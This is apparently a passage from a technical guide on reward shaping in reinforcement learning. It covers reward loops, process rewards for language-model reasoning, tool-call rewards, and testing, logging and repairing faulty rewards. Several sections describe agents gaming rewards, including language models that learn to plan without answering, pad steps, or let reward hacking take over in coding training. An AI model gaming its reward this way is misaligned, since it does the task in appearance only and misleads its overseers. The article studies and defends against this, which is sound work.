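| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The summed credit for a step is its own score plus all later scores. It is positive for the planning steps and negative for the rest, so training makes planning more likely and solving less likely. The scores for the three planning steps add up to 2.71 and those for the whole attempt to 2.54, so the model would have earned more by stopping before it tried to solve the problem. This behaviour is the language-model equivalent of hovering, and Cheng and colleagues, who observed it in training, call it "only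 thinking, not solving".

Their remedy gives the worst step's score to every step up to and including that one, and 0 to later steps. In practice they use a smoother version, which multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls and then sums as before. The last column of the table shows that all nine steps lose credit, and the step with the first error loses the most.

With this change, training on process rewards alone took about 30% as many steps to match training on answer checks, across three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. When the rewards were simply summed, training collapsed almost immediately. The best model also used answer checks for a tenth of its training signal. It scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks.

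Using the minimum doesn't remove every incentive to stop early. In the example, an answer consisting only of the three planning steps would have a minimum of 0.75, far above the −0.70 of the full attempt. Adding steps can lower the minimum but never raise it. Cheng and colleagues found answers with one step, and with none, among the exploits of the process reward model. They dealt with the single-step answers by changing how the algorithm compares solutions to the same problem. An occasional check of the final answer directly addresses the remaining incentive to stop early, because a plan with no answer fails the check.

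### For and against process rewards

The strongest evidence for process reward models comes from choosing among finished solutions, where the model that wrote them can't adapt to the reward model. Cheng and colleagues scored 1,024 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This raised accuracy on MATH to 62.6%, compared with 42.4% for a single attempt and 57.4% for a majority vote, so the scores contain information about which solutions are right. In training, they could also identify which part of a long solution went wrong, which a single reward at the end can't do.

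Outcome rewards can also be exploited. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the answer checker sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive solutions, and a run of these could ruin training within five updates. A judge that scored individual steps might have caught them, if it penalized repetition better than the one Gao and colleagues used.

Other attempts to use process rewards have failed. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model released in 2025, listed process reward models among the approaches that had not worked for them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried dividing solutions into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags, with scores from another language model, from rules that checked intermediate values, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these helped on any of three model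 sizes or either of two datasets. The signals that looked reasonable for linear algebra and for logic differed substantially, so each kind of problem would have needed its own design.

That failure is different from the one Gao and colleagues found. Their process reward taught the model the wrong thing, and bounding the total reward fixed much of the problem, but a bound can't add information that the scores lack. The experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the incentive to pad a sum of positive scores doesn't depend on the model's size.

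For problems with checkable answers, this evidence supports starting with the outcome reward and adding a bounded process reward only if the model rarely succeeds. Process rewards are easier to justify when no program can check the result, but in that case the designer also has no reliable way to notice that the scores have become inaccurate.

### Searches and tool calls

Language models that act as agents work in turns. In each turn the model may search, run a program or call some other tool. The episode ends when the model gives an answer. A designer who wants the agent to use its tools might reward each call.

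Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each search earns 0.1, and the agent has 20 turns with no discounting. If two searches are enough to find the answer, answering on the third turn earns 1.2 in total. Searching on all 20 turns without ever answering earns 2.0. The best plan is to search 19 times and answer on the last turn, for 2.9. As in the corridor with a visible time limit, the success rate can be perfect while the agent wastes most of its turns. If the agent can't see how many turns remain, it may also run out of turns before it answers.

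Designers may penalize wrong answers to discourage guessing, but the penalty also makes not answering more attractive. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that is right with probability p can expect 2p − 1 from answering. On the last turn, another search is worth 0.1, which is more than an answer is worth whenever p is below 0.55.

Rewarding changes in a potential would stop useless searches from earning reward. Let the potential be the estimated chance of a correct answer given everything found so far. Suppose it starts at 0.2, rises to 0.5 after one search and to 0.8 after another. These searches earn 0.3 each, and a third that finds nothing new earns nothing. A correct answer then earns the outcome reward of 1 minus 0.8, or 0.2, because the potential falls to 0 at the end. The total is 0.8, the outcome reward minus the starting potential, and it would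 be the same after any number of searches.

Suppose the algorithm treats running out of turns as the end of the episode, but the potential doesn't fall to 0 there. An agent that never answers then keeps 0.6. If its true chance of being right were 0.6 instead of the estimated 0.8, answering would return only 0.4 on average, so the agent would learn not to answer because of an overconfident estimate.

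Whether the extra signal helps depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. Some algorithms credit every turn with the total reward for the episode, so the potentials cancel and the result is the same as with the outcome reward alone. If the algorithm credits each turn only with the rewards that follow it, the potential acts as a prediction subtracted from the outcome, and a good prediction makes the credit less noisy.

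Rewarding only the outcome is the simplest way to stop an agent from searching just to collect rewards. The agent then gets the same reward whether it runs two searches or nineteen, so a designer who wants to limit searches has to penalize each call, at the risk of encouraging premature answers. The agent also learns nothing until it succeeds. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts at each one, about 92% of problems will produce no success to learn from. A one-time bonus for the first useful call can help the agent until it begins to succeed.

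## Finding the fault before and during training

A designer can find most of the faults described so far in minutes, before any training, by measuring how much reward the environment gives for behaviour chosen in advance. Finding them through training takes much more time and compute, and some faults don't appear in the usual learning curve.

### Scripted trajectories

A scripted trajectory is a fixed list of actions that the designer runs through the environment while adding up the discounted rewards. The script has to run through the real code, including any wrappers the training program adds to the environment, because a calculation on paper assumes that the program computes each reward at the right moment, which is one of the things to check. Six scripts cover the main faults.

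| Script | In the corridor | Fault if it returns more than finishing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Finish directly | Walk right ten times | (the baseline) |
| Approach and wait | Walk to cell 9, then step between cells 8 and 9 until the time limit | Being near the goal pays too much |
| Approach, retreat and finish | Walk to cell 9, step back once, then finish | Stepping back costs too little |
| Repeat each bonus | Enter cell 5, leave, re-enter it, then finish | The program keeps no record of the bonus |
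| Fail early | Fall through the trapdoor, if there is one | Ending the episode saves the agent a cost |
| Run out the clock | Push against the wall in cell 0 until the time limit | Every step earns a wage, or the program handles the time limit wrongly |

The comparison applies only to tasks that the agent should finish. If the agent should stay at the goal, as in FetchReach, the baseline is to arrive and hold still.

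A waiting script can be too short. With the corridor's one-sided progress reward, hovering beside the goal overtakes finishing only after 26 steps, so a 20-step wait would look harmless. It is safer to go round the loop once and then finish. Suppose finishing from the state where the loop starts returns V, and one round of the loop takes k steps and returns c. The extra round raises the return if

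c + γᵏV > V, or equivalently c / (1 − γᵏ) > V.

Looping forever beats finishing exactly when the second inequality holds, so testing a single extra round is enough to detect an endless loop. In the corridor, the extra round raises the return from 1.87 to 1.94. For the test to be valid, the agent must end the round in exactly the state it started in, including any flags and timers.

The designer should score the scripts with the learner's discount factor. If the learner bootstraps at the time limit, the designer should lift the limit for the waiting scripts, because the learner will value the wait as though it continued past the limit. In a random environment, the designer should run each script many times, using the same random seeds for every script.

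A script that completes the task is harder to write for a robot arm. The designer can instead steer the arm by hand, replay the actions of an agent trained earlier, or place the arm just short of the target and script only the last few steps.

Comparing the returns of two trajectories can reveal a fault in a reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards from published research on self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could estimate the return of a car that stays parked and of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher return.

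Knox and colleagues then calculated how much crash risk an agent would accept under each reward. If a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, driving beats parking when the chance of success, p, satisfies 10p − 50(1 − p) > 0, or p > 5/6. This reward would therefore favour driving even if almost one trip in six ended in a crash. Under all nine published rewards, driving would score at least as well as parking even at the crash rate they estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where that standard doesn't apply. The same calculation shows how reliable an agent's last, risky step must be before finishing beats waiting.

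### Scoring a whole ranking

Checking only the best trajectory tells the designer little about how the reward ranks the others, and that ranking matters while the agent is still learning. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposes a score for the whole ranking, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person picks the better trajectory in each of several pairs, and the program checks which one has the higher return. If the person's choice has the higher return in P pairs and the lower return in Q pairs, with no ties, the score is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which ranges from −1 to 1. The full formula also adjusts for ties.

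The designer can compare four trajectories in the corridor: finishing directly, finishing after one extra round beside the goal, hovering there forever, and pushing against the wall in cell 0. The designer prefers the direct finish to the delayed one, and either finish to hovering or pushing, which makes five pairs. The one-sided progress reward ranks both finishes above pushing against the wall but reverses the other three pairs, for a score of −0.2. With a matching penalty for stepping back, the reward ranks all five pairs as the designer does, and the score is 1.

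If the designer had compared only the direct finish with pushing against the wall, the faulty reward would also have scored 1. A high score is therefore reassuring only if the compared trajectories include the loops.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the score helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. All eleven saw the returns of 15 pairs of trajectories and which one in each pair an expert preferred, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

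The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from very few people. The standard error in the group of five was also 20 percentage points. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, these figures mean that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. People with the score also did only slightly less work, changing the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for people without it.

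### Three unit tests, and one for potentials

Scripts compare whole trajectories, while unit tests check single steps against rewards worked out by hand. The examples here use the corridor, where reaching the goal earns 1, each cell moved toward it earns 0.1, and each cell moved away loses 0.1.

The first test checks the reset. After an episode that ended in cell 10, the designer resets the environment, moves right and checks that the reward is 0.1. The designer then repeats the check after an episode that a time limit cut off in cell 4, and again in a newly created environment. If the three rewards differ, some state has carried over from the previous episode.

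The second test checks the move from cell 9 to cell 10, which should give a reward of 1.1, set "terminated" to true and "truncated" to false, and return a last observation that shows cell 10. This test would have caught AntMaze's missing reward and most of the other ordering bugs described earlier. The last observation is hard to check in frameworks that reset finished environments within the same step. Version 1.3.0 of the robot-training framework mjlab, released in April 2026, has an option to turn off same-step resets, according to mjlab's *Changelog*.

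The third test covers a step that changes nothing. Pushing left against the wall in cell 0 should give a reward of 0. Any other result suggests that the code rewards every step, uses a stale position, or rewards the direction of the action instead of its effect. With potential-based shaping, however, the correct auxiliary reward for this step is −(1 − γ)Φ(s), which is 0 only if the potential is 0 or γ is 1.

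A test can catch a bug only where the correct and incorrect code give different answers. If the potential is 0.1 times the cell number, pushing against the wall in cell 0 gives a shaping reward of 0 whether or not the programmer included γ. The changelog contains two similar bugs. mjlab's penalty for electrical power was wrong only for motors with a gear ratio other than 1. Its walking tasks measured foot height from a fixed level instead of from the ground, which was wrong only on rough terrain. Tests with a gear ratio of 1 and a flat floor would have missed both bugs.

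Potential-based shaping allows a stronger test, because the discounted auxiliary rewards must add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) whatever the agent does. The designer can run random actions to the end of an episode and compare the sum with this value. On a direct walk through the corridor, the sum should be 0, but if the code omits γ it is 0.043. That is far larger than rounding error, even though the fault changes no single reward by more than 0.009. The test also detects a stale potential, a missed reset and a terminal state whose potential isn't 0.

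### Solving a small problem exactly

Scripts can find only the loops that the designer thinks of. If the environment has few enough states to list, a program can search all of them for loops.

Value iteration is one way to do this. The program first tries every action in every state, which is only 20 state-action pairs in the corridor, and records the reward and the next state. It then repeatedly sets each state's value to the largest total, over all actions, of the reward plus γ times the next state's value, until the values stop changing. Following the best action from the start state shows what a perfect learner would do. If that path never reaches the goal, the reward is at fault, and the path contains the loop.

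Another way is to treat the environment as a graph, with states as points and moves as arrows, and search for the cycle with the highest average reward per step. This assumes that each action always has the same result. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the search can ignore any cycle that passes through the same state twice on its way round. Such a cycle splits into smaller ones, and its average reward is a weighted average of theirs, so one of them must earn at least as much per step.

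On Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid, a cycle search would have found the push against the wall, which a designer could easily overlook.

The standard method for this search is Karp's algorithm. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* (2013) gives its running time as proportional to the number of states times the total number of moves. A 20 × 20 grid with four moves from each cell has 400 states and 1,600 moves, so the product is 640,000, which is a trivial amount of computation. If the reward also depends on ten checkpoint flags that the agent can collect in any order, the numbers of states and moves each grow by a factor of 1,024, and the product is about 670 billion. Without the flags, the search would report a one-time bonus as an endless loop. A smaller map with two checkpoints is usually a better test.

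A simpler search only checks whether any loop has a positive total reward. The *find_negative_cycle* function in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, returns a cycle whose weights add up to less than zero, so the designer gives it the rewards with their signs reversed. Rounding can cause a false alarm by making a loop whose rewards should cancel exactly come out slightly positive, which whole-number rewards avoid. A correct potential with negative values also causes false alarms because it creates harmless loops with a small positive total. The designer can leave potential-based terms out of the search and check them with the sum test instead.

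Neither graph search takes discounting into account, so the designer still has to estimate the loop's discounted return and compare it with finishing.

### What to log during training

Training can still reveal faults that the scripts missed, especially in environments too large to search. The most useful precaution is to log the task reward and each auxiliary reward separately. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the task return and the shaped return separately too. They surveyed 19 papers on self-driving cars and found that at least 13 used reward shaping. Of those 13, they examined eight closely, and none of the eight specified which part of the reward was shaping.

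Logging each reward term separately also makes it possible to check each one against a simple limit. The goal is ten cells from the start, so real progress can earn at most 1.0 per episode before discounting. An agent that hovers beside the goal under a 100-step limit takes 54 forward steps and earns 5.4 from the one-sided progress reward. A check on the progress term would catch this, but a log of the total reward would show only a rising curve.

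The designer should plot the return alongside the success rate, the episode length and the agent's closest distance to the goal, because each common fault produces a different pattern across these four measures.

| What the logs show | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Return rises, success falls, episodes reach the time limit, and the agent gets very close to the goal | Hovering, or a loop beside the goal |
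| Return rises, success stays low, episodes reach the time limit, and the agent stays far from the goal | A loop near the start or around a repeatable bonus |
| Success is near 100%, but episodes last almost until the time limit | Looping until just before the deadline |
| Return rises, success stays low, and episodes get shorter | Failing early to escape a cost |
| The agent arrives, but the task reward stays at 0 | A reward computed from the wrong state or after the goal has moved |
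| The first reward of each episode is unlike the same reward later on | A stored value left over from the last episode |
| Success is high, but the agent takes a longer route through a checkpoint | A one-time bonus that favours that route |

The first pattern can also come from an agent that hasn't yet mastered a difficult last step. The scripts can tell these cases apart. If finishing yields a higher return than hovering, the reward isn't the problem and the agent may need more practice.

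The success rate can look healthy for a long time even when the reward is faulty. *Reward Shaping* (2026), a developer's account of training an agent to play the card game Slay the Spire 2, describes a reward that penalized every loss of health. The win rate climbed from almost nothing to between 40% and 50%, but fights that should have taken five or six turns were lasting more than 40. The developer noticed the fault from the graph of episode length, and attributes it to the agent playing useless cards to delay the end of each turn. That would make turns longer but wouldn't add any, so the graph revealed the stalling without fully explaining it.

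Even a correct success signal can mislead if the program averages it over the wrong period. If an agent reaches the goal on the last of ten steps, its signal is 0 for nine steps and 1 for the last, which averages to 0.1 even though the agent succeeded. mjlab can now report the value from the last step of an episode instead, and its viewer shows a live bar for each reward term.

Watching episodes is slower than reading graphs, so it makes sense to start with the episodes that have the highest return. Training makes the behaviour in them more common, and they can reveal a loop before it affects the averages. To check a suspicious episode, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing its estimated return with that of a version changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the corrected version has a lower return, the reward probably favours the bad behaviour.

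All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them after watching trained agents. If designers rely only on this to find faults, the reward may suit only one learning algorithm and one length of training, and an agent trained for longer may find a loop that the trial runs were too short to reach.

A low rate of reward hacking at the start of training is also weak evidence that hacking won't take over later. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when this happens as language models learn to write code. The initial rate of hacking didn't determine when it took over, and the timing varied a good deal even between repeats of the same training recipe. Their simulator learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a range of likely times for a new recipe. When they used it to choose the order of training tasks, runs lasted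 96.6% longer before hacking took over, though this delays the problem without removing its cause.

### An automated search for faulty rewards

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison of return with success in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had a language model write the auxiliary reward as a short Python program and trained agents on it with PPO. Most of their tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without shaping, it succeeded in only 2.3% of episodes.

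One generated program gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward with a success rate of about 5%. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, walking in a tight circle indefinitely, with a turn after each forward step, is worth about 1. MiniGrid's goal gives at most 1, and that reward is discounted because the goal is many steps away. A script that circled once before finishing would have exposed the fault without any training.

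Wang and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of revision. In each round, they trained an agent for 500 episodes and calculated its average shaped reward and success rate. An alarm for reward hacking went off if the shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 0.2. An agent earning 0.02 per forward step passes the 0.5 threshold after 25 such steps. A second alarm, for shaping that was too weak, went off if both numbers were below 0.1. The language model then received its old program, the results, any alarms and a fixed list of common mistakes, and wrote a new version. Revision stopped early if the success rate reached 95%. The researchers then trained a new agent on the last version for 3,000 episodes.

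The table gives the average success rate over the last 100 episodes in two of the tasks. The second, KeyCorridor, also involves a key and a locked door. Nearly all the figures come from ten runs with different random seeds. The language model was Claude Haiku 4.5.

| How the reward was written | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
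| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with the results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with the results and the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with the results, the list and the alarms | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100.0% | 29.2% |

The full procedure used up to 4,500 episodes, including the trial runs. With the same number of episodes, agents on DoorKey-8×8 still reached only 4.7% without shaping and 57.9% with a reward written in one attempt. On KeyCorridor, the extra training raised the result with the one-attempt reward from 31.2% to 54.8%, so training time accounts for part of the gain there.

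The average of 58.3% combines results from rewards that worked and rewards that didn't. On DoorKey-8×8, Wang and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points across ten seeds with one of the rewards, compared with 47.5 points across different rewards with the same seed. Retraining on the same reward with a few new seeds is therefore a useful test. If every run fails in the same way, the reward is the likely cause. On the simulated robots Reacher and Hopper, the choice of reward explained much less of the variation, so a single bad run there is weak evidence that the reward is at fault.

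Auxiliary rewards didn't help everywhere. On LavaGap, where agents have to cross a strip of lava, they succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping, 38.2% with shaping rewards written in one attempt, and 54.4% after the rewards were revised.

### What the alarms contributed

The controls suggest that the fixed list of mistakes helped more than the alarms. Revision based only on the results reached 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and did no better on KeyCorridor than using no auxiliary reward. Adding the list raised performance to 87.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. Adding the alarms raised it by a further 10 and 16 points, but these gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and both 95% confidence intervals included zero.

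Most of the 10-point gap on DoorKey-8×8 comes from one run, which reached 1% without the alarms and 100% with them. Excluding that run, the list alone would have averaged about 97%. The alarms may have fixed a failing reward in that run, but one run is not enough evidence that they would do so again.

Wang and colleagues also give a worked example from DoorKey-8×8. The first program gave the agent a reward of 0.01 for each step it held the key, and the trial run had a success rate of 29%. The model removed this reward in its first revision. Success rose to 67%, then 78%, and the final agent reached 99%. By the study's thresholds, neither alarm should have gone off in any of these trials, because the success rate was never below 20%. However, the fixed list included an instruction not to add rewards for every step.

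If most of the benefit comes from the list, the language model could be given it from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same list and a full description of the environment for its first attempt, then comparing that program with a revised version. They used three language models on two tasks, with ten pairs of runs for each combination. Revision changed the average success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

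The test had little chance of detecting an effect in some cases, so this doesn't prove that revision is useless. With Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision raised the average from 84.2% to 99.9%, but six of the ten pairs were tied. The other four all differed in the same direction, but with only four differences the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, which the correction raises to 0.75. Haiku's average on the same task fell from 52.1% to 46.5% after revision.

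In a separate control, the language model tried several candidates instead of diagnosing one. It wrote two programs and revised the better one twice without alarms, within the same budget of calls and episodes. This approach averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for revision with alarms, but neither difference was clear.

The headline figure of 86.7% on KeyCorridor is probably too high. When Wang and colleagues reran the standard procedure in other experiments, with three to five seeds each, the averages ranged from 35% to 71%. The DoorKey-8×8 result replicated much better, with reruns between 93% and 100%.

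### False alarms

An alarm can also make a good reward worse by prompting an unnecessary change. In one set of three-seed reruns, removing the reward-hacking alarm raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it had been giving false alarms. This is plausible because an agent that has learned to pick up the key and open the door, but not yet to reach the goal, collects its bonuses with a success rate near zero. A rule based only on the two averages could mistake this for reward hacking.

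The 29-point rise is weaker evidence than it appears. The study's third alarm, for stalled learning, couldn't go off in trials as short as 500 episodes, so removing it should have changed nothing. Yet success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18% without it, so chance alone can produce differences of this size. Raising the reward threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 should have reduced false alarms, but average success on KeyCorridor fell from 53% to 48%, while lowering the threshold to 0.3 gave 74%.

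The alarms were clearly false for simulated walking and running robots. These tasks have no moment of success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 however well the robot moved, while the average reward was around 2,000. The alarm went off in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

Wang and colleagues replaced the alarm with one that compared the return in the first and second halves of each trial. It warned of a decline if the second half was more than 10% lower, and of stagnation if the two differed by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms but didn't clearly improve the robots' performance. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,215, compared with 2,190 for a single attempt. On Hopper it was 472, while an agent with the standard reward and 600 more episodes of training reached 882. The main problem on Hopper was too little training,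 which an alarm about the reward could not detect.

Before relying on an alarm, a designer can check it by running the scripted trajectories through the same logging code. The trajectory that finishes directly should register as a success without setting off the alarm, and the one that hovers should set it off. If no script can make the success signal true, as in the running tasks, a rule based on the success rate can't distinguish a good reward from a bad one.

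## Repairing the reward and confirming the repair

Each common fault has an obvious first repair, and most of these repairs have a side effect that can look like a new fault.

| Fault | Symptom | First repair | Side effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided progress reward | The agent circles or steps back and forth, and success falls while return rises | Deduct as much for a step away as the agent earns for a step closer | The agent loses reward on detours it has to make, such as around a wall |
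| Missing γ in a potential difference | The auxiliary rewards don't add up to the expected total, and the agent may linger in high-potential states | Multiply the next potential by the learner's own γ | Small steps towards the goal can earn a slightly negative reward |
| Wrong order of operations | The agent arrives but gets no task reward, or gets rewards a step late | Compute the reward after the physics and before moving the goal or resetting | Weights that someone tuned around the error may need tuning again |
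| Stale stored value | The first reward of an episode is wrong | Recompute the stored value at every reset | Each reset may need an extra simulator call |
| Unhandled ending | The agent waits beside the goal until the time limit, or fails early | Set the potential to 0 at true endings, and match the treatment of time limits to the learner | A successful last step can show a large negative reward in the log |
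| Repeatable bonus | The agent repeats one event far more often than the task needs | Give the bonus once per episode and show the agent the flag | The agent has more states to learn, and may still take a longer route for the bonus |
| Reward for expected success | The agent stays in a promising state, or a language model plans without answering | Reward only the change in expected success | An overconfident estimate leaves little reward for the last step |

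### Choosing a repair

The designer should first compare the reward the program computes with the intended formula. If they differ, correcting the code is usually enough. Adjusting the weights to compensate would leave two errors, and fixing one later would expose the other.

If the code matches the formula and a loop still earns more than finishing, the bug is in the formula. Rewriting it as a potential difference is safest when the designer can say how promising each state is.

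Gradually reducing the auxiliary reward to zero suits hints that the agent needs only at the start, but the fault remains for most of the reduction. If the corridor's one-sided progress reward falls in equal steps from 0.1 to 0 over 100 episodes, hovering beside the goal earns more reward than finishing for about the first 80 episodes. The agent then needs enough further training to unlearn hovering.

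The designer can also drop the auxiliary reward and make the goal easier to find by starting episodes near it. An agent that moves at random reaches cell 10 in 20 steps on average from cell 9, compared with 110 from cell 0. Once the agent can reach the goal from cell 9, the designer moves the start back to cell 8, and so on. In a corridor with its goal at cell 100, starting next to the goal cuts the average from 10,100 steps to 200. This adds no new reward loop because the reward doesn't change, but the designer must be able to start episodes anywhere, which is easy in a simulator and often hard on a real robot.

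### Advice that stays out of the reward

Some advice is hard to write as a potential, for example that a cart should usually move in the direction its pole is leaning. Harutyunyan and colleagues, who built the grid with the one-sided reward, proposed converting such advice automatically. A second learner estimates the total advice reward still to come after each action, and the program uses the negative of that estimate as the potential. They claimed this would preserve the best policy as long as the potential started at zero.

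Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in that claim. Let A be the advice reward for a step. As the second learner settles, its potential approaches

Φ(s, a) = −A + γΦ(s′, a′),

so the auxiliary reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) approaches A. The agent ends up with the original advice reward, including any loop it creates. Adding the potential back during action selection should correct for this, but the original proof used the starting potential, which was zero and so had no effect. The program needs the current one.

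Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a 2 × 2 grid with a bad adviser, who gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. With the original conversion, the agent never settled on the best route, even with more random exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed that, but then good advice slowed learning. Positive advice makes the potential more negative as training goes on, so the program adds back a more negative number than the one it used earlier in the reward. This discourages the actions the adviser recommends.

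Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. One set of estimates, Q, learns only from the task reward, and another, P, learns the total advice reward to come. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξP(s, a),

where ξ (xi) starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. When the advice fades, Q contains nothing to unlearn. If the program faded the reward instead, the agent's estimates would still include advice rewards from earlier in training.

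With this method, agents found the best route despite bad advice. When the advice was good, they learned faster than unadvised agents on the 20 × 20 grid and on cart-pole. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the best fade took 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess C. The method also can't help if the advice keeps the agent away from the goal throughout the fade, because Q then has no task reward to learn from.

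### Novelty bonuses that the agent pays back

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. It usually depends on the agent's history, so the designer can't write it as a fixed potential. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then takes all of it back. If Fₙ is the bonus at step n and the last step is N − 1, the deduction is the sum of

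Fₙ / γᴺ⁻¹⁻ⁿ

over all the earlier steps. Dividing by the power of γ makes up for the delay, so the bonuses and the deduction have a discounted total of exactly zero.

The method also works for other bonuses, such as the corridor's one-sided progress reward. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects nine bonuses of 0.1 and loses 0.95 on the last step, so its return is the discounted task reward of 0.914. An agent that hovers until a 100-step limit collects 54 bonuses, worth 5.4 before discounting, then loses 9.66, for a return of 0.

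The proof requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later. Most novelty bonuses meet this condition, but bonuses that reward an agent for keeping many future options open do not.

The large deduction can also mislead the agent. Because it comes at the end of the episode, the agent may at first learn that states near the end are bad, even though those are often the ones it needs to explore. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract a running average from each bonus, which brings both the ordinary rewards and the final deduction close to zero on average. In their first experiments on a grid with a cliff, the agent reached the goal only with this normalization.

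Their later, more general method can take each bonus back after a fixed delay instead of at the end. Forbes and colleagues compared the versions on DoorKey-8×8, the MiniGrid task with a key and a locked door. The bonus was α divided by the number of times the agent had visited the current tile in that episode. The table shows the results with α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 and a limit of 640 steps per episode.

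| Bonus | Training steps until the agent reliably finished | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 635 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62 |
| Taken back at the end, not normalized | Never | 635 |
| Taken back at the end, normalized | 1.26 million | 51 |
| Taken back after ten steps, normalized | 1.19 million | 38 |
| Taken back after one step, normalized | 1.67 million | 38 |

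With the plain bonus, the agent finished but lingered on the way. Near the goal, waiting one more step reduces the return by about 0.005 because it delays the task reward of 1. Waiting on a tile the agent has visited n times adds a bonus of 0.025/(n + 1), so waiting is worthwhile until n reaches 4. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting near the goal is never worthwhile. The plain bonus then took 1.46 million steps, slightly fewer than normalized PBIM's 1.67 million. Each figure appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so small differences mean little.

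Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rarely finds any reward without a novelty bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, by some of the same researchers, tested PBIM, its generalization, and policy-invariant explicit shaping on the game, and none of them beat the plain bonus. All three preserve the best policy in theory, but they interfered too much with learning.

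The paper's method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when that bonus would alter which action is best. It checks this by comparing the agent's estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. ADOPS outperformed the unmodified bonus.

In the corridor with the one-sided progress reward, finishing from cell 9 is worth 1.1. The ideal version of ADOPS would deduct about 0.077 for stepping back, which is just enough to make finishing worth more than looping. In practice, ADOPS has only the agent's estimates, and a small error in them could make looping look better again.

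Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods whose rewards adapt during training. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how fast such a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

### Potential-based rewards on a running robot

Most experiments with potential-based shaping use small grids or simple control tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. The agent controlled ten leg joints and had to follow commands for running speed and turning.

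Jeon and colleagues first tuned a baseline reward for following the commands, with penalties for jerky movement, high torque and falls. They then added three terms, for keeping the body upright, keeping it 0.6 metres off the ground, and keeping the legs symmetrical with the joints straight. One group of agents received these terms directly at every step, another received them as potential differences, and a third trained on the baseline alone. Each group had ten training runs with PPO. They compared the groups by the baseline reward only, so the added terms couldn't inflate the scores.

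The groups trained with potential-based rewards, direct rewards, and the baseline reward all reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher. Its results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for the baseline.

Potential-based and direct shaping differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one added term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based agents performed about equally well across the range. When a term was added directly with a large weight, agents maximized it at the expense of running. The reward for staying upright impaired running the most, because a running robot has to lean and sway.

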